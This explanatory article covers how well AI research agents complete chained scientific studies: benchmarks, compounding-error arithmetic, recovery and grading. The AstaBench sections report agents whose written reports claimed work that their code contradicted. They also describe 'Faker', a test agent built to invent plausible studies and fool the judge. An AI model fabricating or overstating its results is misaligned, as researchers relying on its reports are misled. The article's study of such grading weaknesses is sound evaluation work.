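# How well frontier language models chain scientific tasks, and why errors compound

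## What does it mean to chain scientific tasks, and how is it tested?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. If it is given a question, it usually continues with an answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the largest models, and scientists now use them for parts of their research. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable language models available at a given time, so the term covers different systems in 2024 and in late 2026.

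A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to do research tasks such as searching for papers, opening files and running programs. An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool or runs code, reads the result and chooses its next action. The software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is the *scaffold* (some papers say "harness"). Apodex, a company that builds research agents, publishes the code for a very simple scaffold. It sends the task to the model, carries out any tool call in the reply, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. It stops when a reply contains no tool call, or after 20 rounds. *Apodex 1.1* (Apodex Team, 2026) describes a much more elaborate scaffold, in which a lead agent starts other agents, gives them parts of the job and changes the plan as their results come in.

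A scientific study is a long job for such a loop. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), a method for evaluating models as research assistants, lists seven tasks that researchers commonly perform: posing a question, running preliminary checks, searching the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, analysing the data and writing the report. Together these make a *chained task*, one whose later steps use the results of earlier ones.

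### A small study, and how it goes wrong

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a woodland bird lays its eggs earlier in warm springs. It searches the literature and finds several similar studies and a public table of nest records that volunteers have kept for thirty years. It plans to compare each year's average laying date with the average temperature of March and April. It writes and runs a short program that reads the nest and temperature records and fits a straight line to the yearly averages. As expected, the line slopes towards earlier laying in warmer years, by about three days for each extra degree. The agent works out the uncertainty, draws a figure and writes a report.

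Suppose the table has a column called "first date", which the agent takes to be the date of the first egg. It is really the date a volunteer first visited the nest, and volunteers go out earlier when the weather is fine. The agent makes no mistakes after that. The program has no bugs, the line fits the points, and the report describes the figure accurately. But the conclusion has no support, because the slope may reflect only the volunteers' habits. No error message appears, and the result resembles those in the literature, so nobody has much reason to check it.

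To repair the study, the agent would have to go back to the notes that came with the data, find the right column, and redo everything from the program onwards. *Recovery* means noticing and repairing an earlier error like this before it spoils the final result. If the agent were answering ten unrelated questions instead, misreading one would spoil only that answer. In a chain, the damage depends on where the mistake falls, so using the wrong column ruins the study but misspelling a word in the report is trivial.

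### Questions, subtasks and whole workflows

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. Scientific benchmarks fall roughly into three kinds, based on how much of the chain the model must complete: single questions, isolated research subtasks, and whole workflows.

Single questions contain all the information the model needs, and each has one answer. One well-known example is GPQA, a multiple-choice test written by experts with PhDs to be "Google-proof". Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *FrontierScience* that when GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts 70%. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Scores are also rising on olympiad exams,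 which test the best school students. On *ScienceArena*, a set of thirteen olympiad-style tests published in August 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 89.5% of full marks in physics, 86.3% in chemistry and 95.1% in biology.

An isolated subtask is a part of real research work, given to the model with correct inputs. *CURIE* (Cui, Shamsi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten such tasks from six scientific disciplines. Three of them come from one procedure, reproducing a published quantum-mechanical calculation of a material. The model has to extract the material's structure from the paper, identify the calculation's settings, and turn its steps into code. In real work these tasks would form a chain, but in CURIE the model starts each one from the published paper, so a mistake in the structure doesn't affect the code. The best model averaged 32%, but that figure is out of date because the study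 tested models from the generation of Claude 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models are improving quickly at this kind of task. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer subtask benchmark, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 64.6%.

In a whole-workflow test, the agent receives little more than a research question, sometimes with data, and has to build each step on its own earlier results. For *FrontierPhysics*, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) turned 56 research projects into such tasks with help from the physicists who did the original work. The instructions resemble what a supervisor might tell a student at the start of a project. The agent reviews the literature, chooses its methods, does the research, and submits both numerical results and a paper. AstaBench, a suite of tests from the Allen Institute for AI, also includes complete studies.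 Only this kind of test would have let the agent in the bird study pick the wrong column and carry that mistake through to the report.

### FrontierScience

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built FrontierScience because models were already scoring near the maximum on tests like GPQA. For its Olympiad set, 42 former medallists and national team coaches wrote new short-answer problems. For its Research set, 45 scientists wrote subproblems that a PhD researcher might meet during a project and that should take at least three to five hours to solve. The public version contains 100 Olympiad problems and 60 Research problems. In the January 2026 results, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set.

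The sample problems give only weak support for attributing the drop from 77% to 25% to chaining. One of the Olympiad samples is already a chain: it describes a series of chemical reactions and asks for the structures of five compounds, each made from the one before. An answer earns no credit if any of the five is wrong. The Research samples are broader and less tightly structured. One presents a new conducting polymer and asks why chemists would make it in two stages, how the second stage works, what gives the product its electronic properties and why the approach matters. The model writes one long answer without browsing the web. You et al. accordingly group the Research set with reasoning and question-answering tests, separate from the subtasks of scientific workflows.

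Some of the drop probably comes from the way OpenAI built and graded the set. The team discarded or heavily changed draft Research problems that an internal OpenAI model did well on, so a low score for OpenAI's models was partly built in, though the team filtered the Olympiad problems too. Wang and colleagues also expect more noise in the Research grades. No human experts have taken the test, so nobody knows what a good scientist in a neighbouring field would score. The 25% still shows that a model can be very good at closed problems and much less reliable on open ones, even when it doesn't have to carry out any research.

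That figure was also soon out of date. In June 2026 Apodex reported 87.4% on the Olympiad set and 46.7% on the Research set for its system Apodex-1.0-H. By August the Apodex Team was reporting Research scores of 33.9% for GPT-5.5, 55.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and, for Apodex 1.1, 55.0% as a single agent and 63.3% as a team of agents. These runs are not strictly comparable with the January ones, because Apodex gave its systems tools. It also blocked the websites that host benchmarks so that the agents could not look up the answers. The two Apodex 1.1 scores come from the same model in different scaffolds, which suggests that part of the year's progress came from the software around the models.

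### Step score and full-completion rate

Two numbers can describe how well an agent handles tasks with many steps. The *step score* (or partial score) is the average share of required steps that the agent gets right. The *full-completion rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent gets every required step right.

If an agent attempts ten tasks of ten steps each and gets nine steps right in every task, its step score is 90%. Its full-completion rate is 0%, because it finished no task without an error. An agent that does nine of the tasks perfectly and fails every step of the tenth also has a step score of 90%, but its full-completion rate is 90%.

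In general, if every task has *n* steps, the step score *s* sets limits on the full-completion rate *f*:

1 − *n*(1 − *s*) ≤ *f* ≤ *s*

The upper limit holds because each completed task contributes fully to the step score. The lower limit applies when the errors are spread one to a task, which makes as many tasks fail as possible. If the formula gives a negative number, the lower limit is zero. With ten steps per task, the full-completion rate can be anywhere from 0% to 90% if the step score is 90%, but only from 90% to 99% if the step score is 99%. The product rule, a baseline that treats steps as failing independently, gives one value within these limits.

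The right number depends on the purpose. A scientist who plans to check and finish the work herself may get a lot from an agent that does nine steps in ten, but someone who wants to leave the agent alone overnight needs the full-completion rate. Full completion can also be too harsh a standard, since a missing graph label fails a task just as the wrong column does if both are requirements.

Many benchmarks set a pass mark below full marks. In FrontierScience-Research, an answer needs seven points out of ten to pass. Small changes in scores near the pass mark can cause large changes in the pass rate. When Apodex 1.1 worked as a team of agents instead of alone, its average score rose only from 6.7 to 6.9 points, but its pass rate rose from 55.0% to 63.3%, equivalent to passing five more problems out of 60.

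### How graders check the work

The simplest method is to compare the model's answer with a reference answer, but this can go wrong in basic ways. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine questions from six physics benchmarks. In one case, a model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6*P*/18. These are equal, but the automatic grader compared their form and gave the model zero. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to the grader or a faulty question, and the other four to the model.

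Their corrected scores need careful reading. For four of the benchmarks, they audited only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt and then removed the flawed ones, which raises that model's score almost automatically. The cleanest comparison is on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, where they kept 49 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same grader before and after. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, which is a good reason for caution about any low score on a test that outside experts have not audited.

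Bad work can also match a reference answer. For example, the bird study would pass if the volunteers' habits happened to give the same slope as the birds' real behaviour.

When the agent produces files or programs, a script can grade them, which is called an *executable check*. You et al. use such scripts to compare numerical results with reference values. A script returns the same result every time, but someone has to set the tolerance, and the reviewers in You et al. often found tolerances that would have failed a correct physical model. Work that passes the script can still be poor research, because the accompanying paper may be badly argued or thinly supported.

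To grade arguments and written reports, experts write a *rubric*, a list of specific things a good answer contains, with points for each. Rubrics give credit for intermediate steps, which helps show where a model fails, but they can also let a wrong conclusion pass. The rubric for one FrontierScience problem in plasma physics gives 1.5 points for deriving the correct condition for a wave to become unstable, so an answer that misses only this item still scores 8.5 out of 10 and counts as a success. You et al. guard against this by marking some items as "blockers". A submission scores zero unless it passes the script and satisfies every blocker, and the remaining items only affect the scores of submissions that do both.

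Experts take a long time to read hundreds of long answers, so most of these projects use a *judge model*, a language model that grades the work against the rubric. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 and found that its grades did not differ meaningfully from human ones. They instructed the judge to "treat the rubric as the gold standard" even if the rubric seems wrong. This keeps the grading consistent, but a valid approach that the rubric's author didn't think of will lose points. Judge models may also favour related models. When You and colleagues regraded part of their results with Claude Opus 5.5, its grades agreed with those of their usual judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on almost all of GPT-6 Astra's work, but it was more lenient towards other Claude models.

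Grading errors matter more as tasks get longer. If one item on a ten-item list rejects correct work, it lowers the task's step score by a tenth but turns a full completion into a failure.

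## How do success rates multiply across steps?

Suppose the bird study has only two steps, choosing the right column and writing a correct program. If an agent chooses the right column in 80% of its runs and then writes a correct program in 90% of those, it gets both steps right in 72% of runs (90% of 80%). If it must also write a report, and does so accurately in 95% of the runs that have gone well so far, about 68% of all runs are right from start to finish.

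The same reasoning works for any number of steps:

P(all *n* steps right) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *q*ₖ is the chance that the agent gets step *k* right, given that it got every earlier step right. The formula is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly, however strongly the steps affect one another. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of ways to judge when an agent is likely to be right.

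These rates are hard to measure. If an agent gets each step right 70% of the time, only about 40 runs in 1,000 reach the tenth step without an error, so any estimate of *q*₁₀ uses only those 40. The success rate of step *k* over all runs, *p*ₖ, is much easier to measure. The two rates are equal if the steps are *independent*, meaning that success on the earlier steps doesn't change the chance of success on the next one. The product rule multiplies the *p*'s under this assumption. If the steps are also equally hard, the chance of finishing all *n* steps is *p*ⁿ.

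Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), who use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also assume that the model never corrects a mistake, so that a single error fails the task. On those assumptions, the numbers fall quickly:

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length at which the chance drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | about 3 in 10¹⁶ | 2 steps |
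| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

*GraphFlow* (2026), a paper on software for automating workflows, including clinical ones, applies the multiplication rule to a measured rate. In a pilot, the software succeeded in 97.08% of its attempts to create an order in an electronic health record. If failures were independent, five such calls in a row would all succeed about 86% of the time, and ten about 74%. Real failures are rarely independent. One outage can block several calls at once, while retries and human staff can correct other failures, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

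If each step fails with a small probability ε, a chain of *n* steps fails with a probability of about *n*ε. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) use this approximation in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning*, a study of questions that take several look-ups, each depending on the answer to the last. Ten steps with a 1% error rate fail about 10% of the time (exactly, 9.6%). For 100 steps at the same error rate, the approximation gives a 100% chance of failure, but the correct figure is 63%. A better approximation to the chance of success is e^(−*n*ε), where *n*ε is the average number of errors per run. An agent that averages one error per run therefore completes about 37% of its runs without an error, if the errors are independent.

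The division of a study into steps is partly a matter of choice. Choosing the column and writing the program could be counted as a single step with a success rate of 72%, and the study's overall chance of success would stay the same. So the success rate has to be for the same kind of step that is being counted. It would make no sense to raise a model's score on exam questions to the power of the number of tool calls in a study.

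### How good does each step have to be?

The success rate required per step is the *n*th root of the target success rate for the whole task, where *n* is the number of steps. A 50% chance of finishing ten steps requires 93.3% per step, and a 90% chance requires 99.0%. Over 100 steps, the same targets require 99.3% and 99.9%.

It is also possible to fix the success rate and solve for the length. The number of steps that an agent can finish with probability *s* is

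*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

The number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. That is about 69 steps if the agent gets 99% of them right, 138 at 99.5%, and 693 at 99.9%. A higher chance of finishing requires a much shorter chain, and at 99% per step, an agent has a 90% chance of completing only about ten steps.

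Sinha and colleagues argue from this that scores on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. If a model's 50% length started at one step and doubled with each new version, its success rate per step would rise from 50% to 71%, then 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Someone looking only at single steps would think progress was slowing, although the last version could handle chains 64 times as long as the first.

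The argument's arithmetic is correct, but the later gains are small only in percentage points. Going from 99% to 99.9% means eliminating nine out of every ten remaining errors, and the formula doesn't imply that this is easy. Such gains are also hard to detect. On a test of 100 independent steps, a model that is 99% accurate per step gets a perfect score on 37% of attempts, and a model that is 99.9% accurate does so on 90%. A perfect score therefore can't reliably distinguish the two models, even though the more accurate one can complete chains ten times as long.

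### Why an average step score is not enough

Benchmarks often publish only an average step score. Raising that average to the power *n* gives the success rate for *n* independent steps only if they are all equally likely to succeed. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) uses this calculation, 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%, to illustrate why agents so rarely complete a whole study, but ten independent steps that average 70% can have a different overall success rate if some are harder than others.

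Suppose five of the ten steps always succeed and the other five succeed 40% of the time. The average is still 70%, but the chance of finishing is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If seven steps always succeed and three always fail, the average is again 70% and no run finishes. For a fixed average, the product is largest when all the success rates are equal, so uneven rates lower the chance of finishing below 2.8%. The drop is small unless the rates differ widely. Five steps at 80% and five at 60% give 2.5%.

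Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose one task in ten is so easy that the agent never makes a mistake on it, and on the other nine it gets each step right 66.7% of the time. The average step score is again 70%. The easy tasks contribute 10 percentage points to the full-completion rate and the others 1.6, for a total of about 12%, which is four times what the product rule predicts. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on agent reliability, gives the general result for repeated attempts, which is that when success rates vary, the average of *p*ᵏ is at least as large as the *k*th power of the average *p*. This is a case of Jensen's inequality.

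*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Each agent tried each task three times, and an attempt succeeded only if it left the database in exactly the right state. When agents could not run code, the best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded all three times on about 130 tasks and failed all three times on about 6. It actually succeeded all three times on 190 tasks and failed all three times on 40. These were repeated attempts at the same task, so they don't directly measure a chain of steps, but they show how badly an average can mislead when some tasks are much easier than others.

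Two models with nearly the same average on single problems can also perform very differently on chains. In the training experiments in *h1* (2025), two versions of a model solved 82.8% and 82.7% of single school mathematics problems, but 12.7% and 43.4% of chains of two problems. If success on each problem were independent, both would have solved a little under 69% of the chains. Chaining here seems to require abilities that the single problems don't test, and training on longer problems improved them.

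### When one failure brings others with it

Lin and colleagues give an example in which multiplying the steps' success rates gives the wrong overall rate. An agent has to take two steps, and each succeeds half the time, so the product is 25%. If one coin toss decides both steps, and both succeed on heads, the agent finishes half of its runs. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it never finishes.

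In research, failures often occur together. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), a report on an agent's attempts at AstaBench's harder set of complete studies, describes one way this happens. If the agent can't load a model the experiment requires, it may lose the points for that model's results, the statistical comparisons and the tests of which components matter.

For example, an agent might attempt a ten-step study in which loading the model works 80% of the time. Four later steps are impossible if loading fails, and each of the other nine steps succeeds 90% of the time when it is possible. The average step score is then 81.8%, and raising that to the tenth power gives a 13% chance of finishing. The actual chance is 0.8 × 0.9⁹, or 31%. The first estimate is too low because a failed load counts as five failed steps in the average but makes only one run fail.

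Even a weak connection between steps can matter a great deal late in a long chain. Lin and colleagues derive a formula for the difference between a step's success rate in runs that have been free of errors so far and its success rate in all runs:

*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ = ρ × √(*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)) × √((1 − *R*)/*R*)

*R* is the share of runs with no error before step *k*, and ρ is the correlation between having no earlier error and getting step *k* right. Suppose the agent gets step *k* right in 70% of all runs, *R* is only 5%, and ρ is only 0.1. The agent then gets the step right in 90% of the runs with no earlier error, which is 20 percentage points above its overall rate, and in 69% of the rest. Putting 70% into the product would mean using a rate that comes almost entirely from runs that already contained an error.

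The result also depends on what counts as getting a step right. A grader who looked at each step separately would pass the program in the bird study, since it has no bugs. Lin and colleagues describe an alternative that counts a step as right only if the run can still succeed after it. A step that makes the next one certain to fail would then count as a failure, and the case of two 50% steps that never succeed together could not arise. But often no one can tell in the middle of a run whether it can still succeed.

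If nobody knows how often failures at different steps occur in the same runs, only the limits from the previous section apply. For an average step score of 70% over ten steps, the full-completion rate could be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

### What recovery adds

So far, one error has been enough to ruin a run. Now suppose that the agent checks the result of each step and can try again once. If it gets a step right 70% of the time and notices every error, its success rate per step becomes

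0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 91%

and its chance of finishing ten steps rises from 2.8% to 39%. If it notices only half of its errors, the rate per step is

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 80.5%

and its chance of finishing is 11%.

Agents notice explicit errors more often than plausible ones. In an experiment by Obada Kraishan (2026), which Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) cite in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents flagged an explicit error from a tool in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. If each try at a step had a 70% chance of success and the agent retried once when it noticed an error, it would have a 32% chance of finishing ten steps at the higher detection rate and a 14% chance at the lower one. The wrong column in the bird study is a plausible error.

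Extra retries don't make up for poor checking. An agent that notices half of its errors and can retry as often as it likes still reaches only 82% per step, or 14% over ten steps, because it never goes back to a wrong result that has passed its check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out the general case in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* Suppose the check rejects at most a share *r* of the attempts at each step, and at most a share *a* of the results it accepts are wrong. With up to *m* attempts per step, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is at least

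[(1 − *r*ᵐ)(1 − *a*)]ⁿ

Raising *m* makes *r*ᵐ smaller but does not change *a*. A 90% chance of success requires *a* to be below about 1% for ten steps and 0.1% for 100 steps. A stricter check may lower *a* enough, but it may also reject more good work, which takes more time and attempts.

When the check is good enough, retries can make a long chain likely to succeed. In a made-up example from Liu and colleagues, a chain has 100 steps, and the check rejects half of the attempts at each step. At most 2 in 10,000 of the results it accepts are wrong. The chance of passing every check at the first attempt is about 1 in 10³⁰. With up to 12 attempts per step, the agent gets all 100 steps right more than 95% of the time and needs an average of fewer than 200 attempts in total.

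The timing of the checks matters too. An agent that gets 70% of steps right but can only test the finished ten-step study needs about 35 attempts on average, or roughly 350 steps, to succeed once. If it can check each step perfectly as it goes and repeat only the ones that fail, it needs about 14 steps on average.

These calculations treat retries as independent, which is often too optimistic. An agent that misunderstood "first date" the first time will probably misunderstand it again. Suppose retries can never fix a third of the failures at each step. Even with perfect checking, the success rate per step can then rise from 70% to at most 90%, which gives at most a 35% chance of finishing ten steps.

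An agent may also notice an error several steps after making it. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run with no errors has a 3% chance of picking one up at each step, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. After 100 steps, about 5% of runs are free of errors if the agent never repairs anything, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance per step of repairing an existing error. The probabilities are invented, so they don't show how often real agents recover, but a modest ability to repair errors makes a large difference over a long run.

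These corrections should not be applied to a step score that already includes recovery. If an agent could rerun its code and fix its mistakes during a test, a score of 70% reflects those repairs, and adding a retry to the formula would count them twice.

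## What did AstaBench find when agents had to complete a whole study?

Under the product rule, an agent that gets 70% of its steps right has about a 3% chance of finishing a ten-step study. Testing that prediction requires a benchmark that reports both a step score and a full-completion rate for the same studies. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released one in August 2025 as part of AstaBench.

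### The suite

*AstaBench* combines 11 benchmarks in four categories, with just over 2,400 problems in all. About 1,900 are for testing, and the rest are for developing agents.

| Category | What the agent has to do | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Literature understanding | Find papers, answer questions from them, build tables that compare them | 617 |
| Code and execution | Write short analysis programs, get other researchers' code running, reproduce published results | 982 |
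| Data analysis | Find a hypothesis that a dataset supports | 239 |
| End-to-end discovery | Carry out a study and write it up | 80 |

Whole studies make up 4% of the test problems but count for a quarter of the overall score, because that score is the plain average of the four category scores.

The October 2025 *AstaBench* paper covers 57 agents with 22 kinds of scaffold, including several commercial products for searching the literature. Ai2 supplied standard tools, including a search engine that leaves out papers published after a set date, so agents that used these tools could not do better just by having access to more papers or newer ones. Many of the agents were specialists, and only 18 of the 57 could attempt problems in every category when Ai2 launched the benchmark.

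ReAct, the simplest general scaffold in the suite, is a loop much like the one Apodex publishes. With GPT-5 it scored 44.0% overall, second to Ai2's own Asta v0 at 53.0%, which identifies the type of task and passes it to a specialised agent. Agents were already strong at some single skills. Several tools scored about 85% or more at writing referenced answers to questions about the literature, and GPT-5 in ReAct solved 78% of the short data-science programming problems.

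Asta v0 scored higher on whole studies (69%) than on literature (62%), code (48%) or data analysis (33%). The scoring rules explain much of the gap between whole studies and data analysis. A data analysis answer's score is the product of three marks from a judge model, so an answer that earned 70% on each would get only 34%. The end-to-end category, which covers whole studies, uses a step score, so an agent can do well without completing any study. That category also accounts for about eight of the nine points by which Asta v0 led GPT-5 overall.

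### Where the studies came from

The end-to-end category has two parts, E2E-Bench and E2E-Bench-Hard, each with 40 test tasks and 10 development tasks. Every task is an AI research study, usually about language, and the agent can do the whole experiment in software.

For E2E-Bench, Ai2 collected 288 papers from computational linguistics conferences since 2021, each with at least 100 citations. A program picked two papers at random, had a language model propose up to five research ideas that combined them, and repeated this until it had about 400 ideas. It then simplified, filtered and ranked them. Human raters reviewed the top-ranked ideas, fixed or discarded the infeasible ones, and kept 50. The idea generator belongs to CodeScientist, one of the agents Ai2 later tested, so CodeScientist may have had a slight advantage, although Ai2 intended the benchmark to be neutral between agents.

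A different system, HypER, generated the Hard tasks. It starts from a highly cited paper, identifies a research trend, proposes an idea and refines it using excerpts from related papers. Human raters again removed or fixed impossible tasks, but this time the tasks were not simplified. Ai2 describes the Hard tasks as more complex and less structured.

One E2E-Bench task concerns a model that recognises emotions in conversations. The existing model links each remark to earlier ones by fixed rules about who spoke and when. The agent has to add links between remarks with similar content and test whether this improves recognition. The instructions specify the dataset, limit the pilot to 20 conversations, suggest a similarity threshold of 0.8 and allow up to three extra links per remark. The agent must then train the changed model and compare it with the original and with a version that links every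 remark to all recent ones. It must also count the added links, draw some of the networks of links, and work out which kinds of conversation benefit most.

In one Hard task, the agent has to test whether two ways of prompting a language model work better together than separately. It has to build both methods and a mechanism that adjusts the balance between them, test four conditions on questions that need several steps of reasoning, and report significance tests, effect sizes and confidence intervals. It should start with ten training questions, go on to 100 if that works, and stop before the full experiment so that a human can check the results.

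For each task, the agent submits a report, its code, a log of its actions, and any other research products, such as datasets and tables of results.

These instructions supply the question, the hypothesis and most of the experimental design, and the standard tools for these tasks don't include the literature search. *AstaBench* acknowledges that the tasks only weakly test the ability to come up with ideas and plan. They mainly test the second half of a study, from writing the code to writing the report. Completing all of them would therefore show little about whether an agent can choose a good question, and agents that fail do so even though they were given a detailed plan.

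### How the judge grades a study

Each task has its own rubric, typically with 10 to 15 required steps, such as downloading the right dataset or choosing the right baseline for comparison. A language model drafted the rubrics, and human annotators checked and corrected them. Because the studies are new and have no known results to compare with, the rubric mainly covers whether the agent carried out the required steps. It would catch an error like the wrong column in the bird study only if one of its items covered the choice of column.

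A judge model checks the report, the code and the other products separately for each rubric item. For each source, it decides whether the agent met the requirement, failed it, or left no evidence either way. An item counts as met if at least one source shows that the agent met the requirement and none shows that it failed.

The comparison exposed many false claims. In a breakdown of graded items, the reports appeared to satisfy 60% of the requirements, but this included 16% of all requirements for which the code or products showed otherwise. Another 3% had support in the code or products but no evidence in the report. The agents therefore met about 47% of the requirements, and a judge that read only the reports would have overestimated that share by 13 percentage points.

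When a human checked 50 of the judge's decisions, 92% were correct. Some of the mistakes were too lenient, with the judge accepting a vague mention in the report or code that missed an important idea in the experiment. If errors occurred independently at this rate, the judge would grade all ten items of a ten-step study correctly 43% of the time.

### The first results

Asta v0 passes whole studies to a specialised agent called Asta Panda. Panda writes a plan and works through it one step at a time. For each step it writes and runs code, reflects on the output, then either rewrites the code or moves on. After too many failures it makes a new plan from the point where it got stuck. The table compares it with some of the other agents in *AstaBench*, which gives full-completion rates for only three of them.

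| Agent and model | Step score, E2E-Bench | Step score, Hard | Full completion, E2E-Bench | Full completion, Hard | Cost per task, E2E-Bench and Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Panda, Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.5% | 68.2% | 0% | 3% | $10.64 and $14.49 |
| CodeScientist, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.3% | 64.5% | 5% | 3% | $2.76 and $3.55 |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.5% | 38.9% | not given | not given | $0.75 and $0.84 |
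| ReAct, GPT-5 | 30.0% | 42.1% | not given | not given | $0.40 and $0.58 |
| Faker, GPT-4.1 | 39.2% | 25.4% | 0% | 0% | $0.03 and $0.03 |

The scaffold made a large difference to the step score. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18 points higher in Panda than in ReAct on E2E-Bench, and 29 points higher on the Hard set, at 14 to 17 times the cost. Panda's scores include the benefit of rerunning and repairing its code, but it still finished only one of 80 studies.

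CodeScientist had lower step scores but finished three studies, two more than the agent with higher step scores. A difference that small could easily be luck.

*AstaBench* explains the near-zero completion rates by compounding. For Panda, the product rule predicts about two completed studies out of 80 if each has ten steps, and fewer than one if each has fifteen. Panda completed one, which is close to both predictions. But 40 tasks per set is too few to test the rule, because an agent that could finish 10% of such studies would still finish one or none out of 40 about 8% of the time. Complete success was rare, which fits the compounding explanation but doesn't support it much more than others.

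Some of the other studies may have failed only on a minor requirement, such as drawing the networks in the emotion-recognition task. Without a breakdown of the items the agents missed, it's hard to know how many failures were this minor and how many spoiled the result.

### Why the completion rate appears as 1%, 3% and 5%

Ai2 has published three different figures for full completion. The first version of *AstaBench*, from October 2025, reported an observed rate of 1%. A later version omits that figure, mentions a maximum of 5%, and adds the rates in the table above. The *AstaBench update* (2026), which reports tests of newer models, gives 3% for Ai2's best agent of 2025.

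The 5% figure is CodeScientist's result on E2E-Bench, where it completed two of 40 studies. The 3% figure is for the Hard set, where Panda and CodeScientist each completed one of 40, or 2.5% before rounding. Ai2 doesn't explain the earlier 1%, but that figure probably combines the two sets, since Panda completed one study out of 80, or 1.25%. If so, the agent's performance didn't change between the three publications.

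### Faker, the agent that does no research

To check the scoring, Ai2 included an agent called Faker, which runs no experiments. It uses GPT-4.1 to make up a report, code and other products that look like successful research. Faker cost about three cents a task and got a step score of 39.2% on E2E-Bench and 25.4% on the Hard set.

On E2E-Bench, some agents that tried to do the work scored no better than Faker, which invented its studies. GPT-5 in ReAct got 30.0%. Panda, using the same GPT-4.1 as Faker, got 36.6% and cost $7.61 a task. The scoring could not reliably distinguish invented studies from attempted ones, but the margins of error are between 7 and 12 points, so these results don't show that inventing a study beats attempting one. The scoring separated them better on the Hard set, where GPT-5 in ReAct and Panda both finished about 14 to 17 points ahead of Faker.

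The three-way check is good at catching a report that disagrees with the code, but Faker writes everything itself and can make its documents agree. If a rubric item requires a comparison with the original model, a plausible program and a made-up table of results may satisfy the judge.

A step score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that the agent did 70% of the research. If we roughly correct for this by treating Faker's score as zero, Panda earned about 51% of the remaining points on E2E-Bench and 57% on the Hard set. The correction is rough because an honest agent may lose some of the points that Faker got without doing the work. For example, an honest agent might report that its training run crashed, which gives the judge clear evidence of failure that Faker's reports never contain.

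The problem also affects the compounding calculation. The original 70% is right for predicting how often the judge will pass a whole study, since the same judge scores both the steps and the study, but it is probably too high for predicting how often the agent really completes one. At 57% per step, ten independent steps would all succeed less than 0.4% of the time.

Faker completed none of the 80 studies, according to the judge. If it had a 39% chance of satisfying each item, and the items were independent, it would pass a ten-item rubric about once in 12,000 attempts. Full completion is therefore much harder to fake than a step score. But in 2025 full completion hardly separated the agents, since the best agent finished three studies and Faker finished none.

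### The April 2026 rerun

At the end of April 2026, Ai2 published results for six newer models, all in the plain ReAct scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an overall score of 58.0%, at an average cost of $3.54 per problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.5%, GPT-5.5 52.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 49.6% and GPT-5.4 46.5%. GPT-5.5 cost $1.61 per problem. In the October 2025 results, GPT-5 had scored 44.0% in the same scaffold, at 31 cents per problem.

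GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six on code and data analysis, and narrowly beat the best Claude run on literature. It still finished 5.1 points behind Opus 4.7 overall, and only the fourth category, end-to-end discovery, could have caused this. If the overall score is still the average of the four categories, GPT-5.5 must have trailed by more than 20 points in that category. Ai2 also reports that Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on end-to-end discovery by 10.2 points, or 17%, which puts Opus 4.7 at about 70% and GPT-5.5 at no more than about 50%.

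The April comparison is AstaBench's best evidence that doing well on individual research tasks doesn't guarantee doing well on a complete study. In 2025 the agents that did best on complete studies had specialised scaffolds, so it was hard to tell how much of their performance came from the model. In April both models ran in the same simple loop, and the one that did better in every component category did much worse on complete studies.

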